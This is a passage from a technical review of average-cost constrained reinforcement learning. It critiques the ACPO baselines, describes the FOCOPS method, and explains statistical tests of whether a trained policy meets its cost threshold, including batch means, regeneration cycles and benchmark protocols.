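Agnihotri and colleagues describe their PPO and ATRPO baselines in two ways. In some places, the baselines ignore the constraint and serve as an upper bound on the reward. In others, the baselines use a "Lagrangian" objective, and the researchers report that these versions earned the least reward on several tasks without meeting the constraints. They take this as evidence that adding a Lagrangian to an unconstrained method isn't enough.

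But the Lagrangian versions never learned a multiplier. Agnihotri and colleagues chose a weight m by hand for each task and kept it fixed, weighting the reward by 1 − m and the cost by m. Dividing through by 1 − m gives a multiplier of m/(1 − m). Their weights ran from 0.45 to 0.60, so the multipliers ran from 0.82 to 1.5. A fixed multiplier can't produce the right policy for the machine, and on other tasks it takes a careful search to find a good one. In the objective they print, m also multiplies the KL divergence, so changing the weight on cost also changes the length of each step.

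They add that no value of m satisfied the constraints on Ant-Gather, Bottleneck or Grid. This is hard to reconcile with ACPO meeting the constraint on Ant-Gather. At m = 1 the reward disappears from the objective, so the baseline only tries to reduce cost. If ACPO can find a policy that meets the threshold, a working baseline should usually find one too. There may have been a problem with how these baselines were trained, such as the step length.

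The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. They show that ACPO outperformed CPO and PCPO at one high discount factor, but not that it outperforms a method that adjusts its multiplier, which is the most common alternative in practice.

### A first-order alternative

In *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2022) restates the average-cost version of CPO and then proposes a simpler method. Zhang lists random sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the approximate inversion of H as sources of error in CPO and ACPO. These errors make recovery steps necessary, and Zhang warns that those steps may not always work well.

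The new method, FOCOPS, first solves the constrained problem as if the operator could set every action probability separately. The best policy has the form

π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp((A_r(s, a) − λ·A_c(s, a))/β),

where β controls how far the policy moves. Actions with a high reward advantage become more likely, and those with a high cost advantage less likely. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate π* with ordinary gradient steps, and skips data from states where the new policy has already moved too far. It needs neither H nor a recovery step.

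In return, FOCOPS does not compute the exact multiplier λ, which would require sums over all actions in every state. It uses a fixed β chosen by trial and error and updates λ by dual ascent. On the machine, with average costs and exact advantages, these updates would bring back the swings described in the section on multipliers, because the log-odds of running fast would change in proportion to 2/3 − λ.

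Zhang compared FOCOPS with CPO and with versions of PPO and TRPO that use learned multipliers. Six simulated robots had to walk without exceeding about half the speed of an unconstrained agent. The table gives mean cost totals over 10 seeds, with the reward in brackets.

| Robot | Threshold | CPO | PPO, learned multiplier | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.1 | 100.3 (1,406) | 98.8 (1,291) | 102.8 (1,830) |
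| HalfCheetah | 152.0 | 150.1 (1,471) | 151.5 (1,141) | 152.4 (1,612) |
| Hopper | 82.8 | 80.4 (1,167) | 81.3 (1,434) | 81.8 (1,953) |
| Humanoid | 20.1 | 15.8 (3,953) | 18.9 (471) | 18.6 (4,530) |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 23.9 (20) | 24.7 (30) | 25.3 (32) |
| Walker2d | 81.9 | 78.1 (1,040) | 81.7 (2,074) | 81.3 (2,486) |

CPO met the cost threshold on all six robots but earned less reward than FOCOPS on each. FOCOPS exceeded two thresholds, by at most about 3%. PPO with a learned multiplier met five thresholds and exceeded the other by under 1%, but its reward collapsed on Humanoid. TRPO with a learned multiplier exceeded four thresholds, once by about 17%. Learned multipliers can therefore control costs well on some tasks, which makes the fixed-weight baselines in the 2024 paper look even weaker.

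These results come from the discounted version of the problem. Zhang calls the extension to average costs natural. Zhang also says that FOCOPS outperforms both CPO and ACPO, but the comparison includes no version of ACPO.

### Work since 2024

No one appears to have published an independent replication of either ACPO algorithm. Agnihotri and colleagues promised to release their code on GitHub, but no repository seems to be public. The Agnihotri thesis reprints the 2024 results with the same five runs per task. CPO does have public implementations, which the 2024 paper used for its baselines. To try the average-cost version, one can start from one of these, replace the discounted advantages and cost estimate, and keep the cost advantages on their original scale.

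Recent trust-region research has mostly not addressed average cost constraints. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO's update and keeps its cap on KL divergence. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses neural networks, but defines its rewards and costs as discounted sums.

The newer average-cost algorithms described earlier, from Wei and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Satheesh and colleagues, use other approaches. Wei and colleagues still describe the constrained average-reward problem as poorly understood. None of the three groups provides the missing comparison of ACPO with a well-tuned CPO and a learned multiplier on a task whose costs take thousands of steps to appear.

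## Testing whether a trained policy meets the threshold

No training method described so far guarantees that the final network meets its threshold, so someone has to measure that network's cost directly. A sound test has five steps:

1. Freeze the policy exactly as it will run in deployment.
2. Run it for a long time from several starting states, some cheap and some costly, and record the costs without discounting.
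3. Drop the early part of each run.
4. Compute the average cost, with a confidence interval that allows for correlation between steps.
5. Pass the policy if the whole interval is at or under the threshold, and fail it if the whole interval is above. Otherwise, collect more data.

### Sampled or deterministic actions

Freezing a policy means fixing the network's weights, any running averages that rescale its inputs, and the rule that turns its output into an action. This last rule is easy to overlook. Training usually samples actions at random, but Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, test their final policies with the mean action. Zhang and Ross and the 2024 ACPO experiments also used deterministic actions.

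The machine's optimal policy runs fast in Cool with probability 0.238. Its deterministic version always picks the likelier action, so it always runs slow. This lowers the average cost from 0.3 to 0.2 and the reward from 0.867 to 0.8. An infeasible policy can therefore pass a deterministic test, as the section on trust-region updates showed. Making a policy deterministic can also raise its cost. A policy that runs fast with probability 0.51 has an average cost of 0.39, but its deterministic version always runs fast and has an average cost of 0.5.

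With continuous actions, removing the noise can also raise or lower the cost. Suppose a robot's action sets its speed immediately, and each step above a speed limit incurs a cost of 1. If the mean action gives a speed just under the limit, the robot speeds on almost half of its steps with Gaussian noise and on none without it. If the mean is just over the limit, removing the noise increases the share of speeding steps from just over half to all of them.

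Some policies take a multiplier or a cost tally as an input, so the test has to keep updating that number the way the deployed system will.

### Run length and starting states

The table gives the expected average cost of the always-fast policy over runs of different lengths. Its long-run average cost is 0.5.

| Length of run | Starting in Cool | Starting in Hot |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.284 | 0.716 |
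| 1,000 steps | 0.377 | 0.623 |
| 5,000 steps | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.499 | 0.501 |

In a 500-step test from Cool, this policy's average cost is, in expectation, below the threshold of 0.3. Repeating the test makes the policy more likely to pass wrongly. The mean of 100 such runs is under 0.3 about 70% of the time, and the mean of 1,000 runs about 95% of the time, because extra runs give a more precise estimate of the expected 500-step average from Cool, which is lower than the long-run average.

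Starting some runs in Hot exposes the problem, since 0.284 and 0.716 can't both be the long-run average. A tester who doesn't know the mixing time can keep doubling the run length until the average costs from different starting states match to within their margins of error. If they never match, the policy may have several recurrent sets, in which case it has no single average cost to test.

Dropping the first 2,000 steps removes more than 99% of the starting state's influence under both the always-fast and always-slow policies. The starting state hardly matters in one very long run. Over a million steps of the optimal policy, starting in Cool lowers the expected average by only 0.0001, far less than the standard error of 0.012.

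Statisticians face the same problem in Markov chain Monte Carlo, which estimates a quantity by averaging over a long simulated run. Flegal, Haran and Jones (2008), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, consider it unnecessary to drop the early part of the run if the starting point is reasonable. In one of their examples, where the true value is 2, a 1,000-step run gave 2.003 from a sensible start and 13.06 from a remote one.

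### Confidence intervals for correlated steps

The machine usually stays in the same state from one step to the next, so a standard error that treats steps as independent is far too small. Over 1.5 million steps of the optimal policy, that standard error would be 0.0004, but the true one is about 0.01.

The method of batch means allows for the correlation. Split the n recorded steps into m batches of k steps each. Let Y₁, …, Y_m be the average cost in each batch, and Ĵ the average over all of them. Then

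σ̂² = k/(m − 1) · Σ (Y_j − Ĵ)²,

and the 95% confidence interval is

Ĵ ± t · σ̂/√n,

where t comes from Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom and is about 2 unless there are very few batches.

The batches have to be much longer than the mixing time, so that neighboring batches are nearly independent. Flegal and colleagues suggest √n as a convenient length. For 1.5 million steps, that gives batches of 1,225 steps, only 3.5 times the mixing time of the machine's optimal policy. The estimated standard error is then about 15% too small, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true cost only about 90% of the time. With 100 batches of 15,000 steps, the estimated standard error is off by about 1%.

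Using too few batches causes a different problem, because the variance estimate can itself be unstable (Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Khare, 2019, *Estimating accuracy of the MCMC variance estimator*). With 100 batches, random variation in the estimated standard error is about 7%, but with 10 batches it is about 24%. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021) describes a program that chooses the batch length automatically. After a warm-up, it starts with 128 batches of 16 steps and keeps doubling their length until the batch averages pass statistical tests and the interval is narrow enough.

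Regeneration cycles avoid the choice of a batch length. Each time the machine overheats, its future becomes independent of its past, so the stretches from one overheating to the next are independent of each other. If cycle r has N_r steps and a total cost of C_r, then

Ĵ = ΣC_r / ΣN_r,

standard error = √(Σ(C_r − Ĵ·N_r)²) / ΣN_r.

Jones, Haran and colleagues (2005) analyze an equivalent estimator in *Fixed-Width Output Analysis for Markov Chain Monte Carlo*. Under the optimal policy, a cycle lasts 1,667 steps on average, so a run of 1.5 million steps contains only about 900 cycles.

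Jones and colleagues note that cycles of this kind are useless in extremely large state spaces, where the process hardly ever returns to a given state. Statisticians have looser definitions of regeneration for such cases, but *Multivariate strong invariance principles in Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2022) reports finding almost no regenerations in practice, even in long runs. However, every restart begins a new cycle if the simulator draws each new starting state independently and the policy keeps no memory of earlier attempts.

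Neither method works on a run with too few costly events. *Regenerative Rejection Sampling* (2026) warns that in short runs, the estimate and its estimated variance are highly correlated, so the intervals miss the true value too often. In about 37% of 500-step runs from Cool, the always-fast machine never overheats, and batch means then give a cost of 0 with a margin of 0. The remedy is to make several independent runs that are long enough and calculate the standard error from the spread of their averages.

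### Deciding whether the policy passes

Suppose the tester makes 20 runs of 200,000 steps, ten from each state. For the machine's optimal policy, the interval is about 0.3 ± 0.013. The policy's true cost is exactly at the threshold, so the upper end of the interval will almost always be above it, and the policy will fail. The designer has to either accept a stated tolerance or train toward a lower threshold. Even a policy with a true cost of 0.28 needs about 4 million test steps for a 90% chance of passing.

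A tester may extend the runs until the confidence interval is narrow enough. Flegal and colleagues recommend a minimum run length before checking the width, because a variance estimate from a short run can be much too small. Stopping as soon as the interval falls below the threshold is invalid, because each additional check gives a policy that violates the constraint another chance to pass.

Testing many saved networks and keeping one that passes causes the same bias. If 20 networks all have a true cost just above the threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes (treating the tests as independent). The chosen network therefore needs a second test on new runs.

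### What a passed test leaves open

In an ergodic process, almost every infinitely long run has the same average cost, but shorter stretches can differ greatly. Under its optimal policy, the machine is never in Hot during 30% of 1,000-step stretches and is in Hot throughout another 4%. If long spells of heat do extra damage, or a regulator averages over a fixed window, the tester should also report the worst stretches.

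Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the spread of costs per episode for the driving task from the section on multipliers, in which a simulated car has to reach a goal near an unsafe area:

| Method | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO, learned multiplier | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
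| PID multiplier | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté RL | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

CPO's mean episode cost is 16.75, but one episode in a hundred has a cost of 73 or more. The PID method has a lower mean than CPO but a higher 99% quantile. At most 1% of Sauté RL's episodes account for its small mean, so the cost of those episodes must average at least 22. These figures come from training episodes, so they don't describe any single frozen policy.

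Tetteh and Fleming tested frozen policies for 100 episodes each. On a navigation task with a budget of 25 per episode, CPO's mean cost was 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Across five algorithms and three navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Stricter constraints didn't help on the tasks with many hazards, because the reward collapsed before the worst episodes came within the budget. On two locomotion tasks, several methods, including ordinary multipliers with a lower budget, brought the worst episodes within the budget without losing the reward.

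Dropping the early part of each run is right for estimating a long-run average, but it hides any harm done there, so the tester should report the early costs separately. Testing the finished policy also misses harm done during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* measures that harm by the share of training episodes that exceed the cost budget, the average excess in those episodes, and the average cost of all training episodes.

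The hardest costs to account for are those in states that the test never reaches. Suppose that at each step the machine has a one-in-ten-million chance of breaking permanently, after which every step costs 1. The long-run average cost is then 1 under every policy, but a test of 4 million steps has a 67% chance of missing the fault. If the machine doesn't break during the test, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a break per step is below about 3 in 4 million. Ruling out permanent failure requires knowledge of how the system works.

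### What current benchmarks measure

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a bound on expected discounted cost as the most common setting in practical work, but the usual tests report undiscounted totals per episode. For agents trained on recorded data, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows the standard protocol of the DSRL benchmark, which also uses undiscounted totals.

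| Benchmark or study | Constraint as defined | Cost reported | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (Ji and colleagues) | Discounted sum | Mean per episode, budget 25 | 10 evaluations, several seeds |
| CRAX (Tomilin and colleagues) | Discounted sum | Mean per episode, budget 25 | 128 episodes, ten seeds |
| DSRL protocol | Undiscounted total | Mean per episode, budget 5 or 10 | 20 episodes, three training runs |
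| Tetteh and Fleming | Undiscounted total | Mean and worst tenth, budget 25 | 100 episodes per training run |

A policy can meet a budget on discounted cost and still far exceed it on total episode cost. Ji and colleagues train with γ = 0.99. At that discount factor, a steady cost of 0.1 per step has a discounted sum of 10, well within a budget of 25, but it adds up to 100 over a 1,000-step episode. The per-step threshold also depends on how the budget is converted. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the budget by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, that would give 0.25, ten times the 0.025 obtained by dividing by the episode length.

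Episode totals can also favor agents that fail early. A robot that incurs a cost of 0.2 per step but falls after 100 steps has a total cost of 20, which is within the budget. Dividing the total cost of all episodes by their total number of steps avoids this.

These benchmarks support claims about the mean cost of one episode, which in Safety-Gymnasium lasts up to 1,000 steps, from the benchmark's own starting states. For a robot with a speed limit, that mean is probably close to the long-run average, because the cost depends on the robot's current speed. But in the Safety-Gymnasium task where a robot drives to a series of goals, the goal moves after each success and the rest of the layout changes only at a reset. Without resets, the robot would face one layout forever. As with the coin-tossing plant, the mean over layouts could meet the budget while the long-run average in some layouts was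 far above it, and longer runs wouldn't remove the differences between layouts.

Averaging over training runs can also hide failures. If three networks have costs of 10, 15 and 45, their mean is within a budget of 25, but the third network exceeds it. Even if an algorithm has a published score, the network that will be deployed still needs its own test, because results for the same algorithm can differ between studies. On the same navigation task, Ji and colleagues reported a mean cost of 27.4 and a reward of 20.5 for CPO, while Tetteh and Fleming reported a cost of 19 and a reward of 2.9.

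To support a long-run claim, benchmarks could run each frozen policy for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps and report the cost per step with an interval at each length. Zhang and Ross already measured rewards over 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

### Symptoms, likely causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The policy passes short tests and fails long ones | Runs are short compared with the mixing time and start in safe states | Add costly starts and double the length until the results agree |
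| Different starts never agree | Several recurrent sets, or extremely slow mixing | Report each start separately and look for states the run never leaves |
| The interval is narrow but costly events are rare | Batches are too short, or there are too few cycles | Count the costly spells and lengthen the batches |
| The average over training is right but the final policy's cost is wrong | The multiplier is still swinging | Test several late networks, then retest the chosen one on new runs |
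| The cost changes when exploration noise is off | The constrained policy depended on randomness | Test with the actions that deployment will use |
| The multiplier rises without end | No feasible policy, or a cost estimate that is too high | Train on cost alone to find the lowest achievable average |
| The critic's values drift steadily up or down | A wrong estimate of the average cost | Compare the estimate with costs from new runs |
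| Cost is low and restarts are frequent | The agent uses restarts to escape costly states | Count restarts as a second cost |
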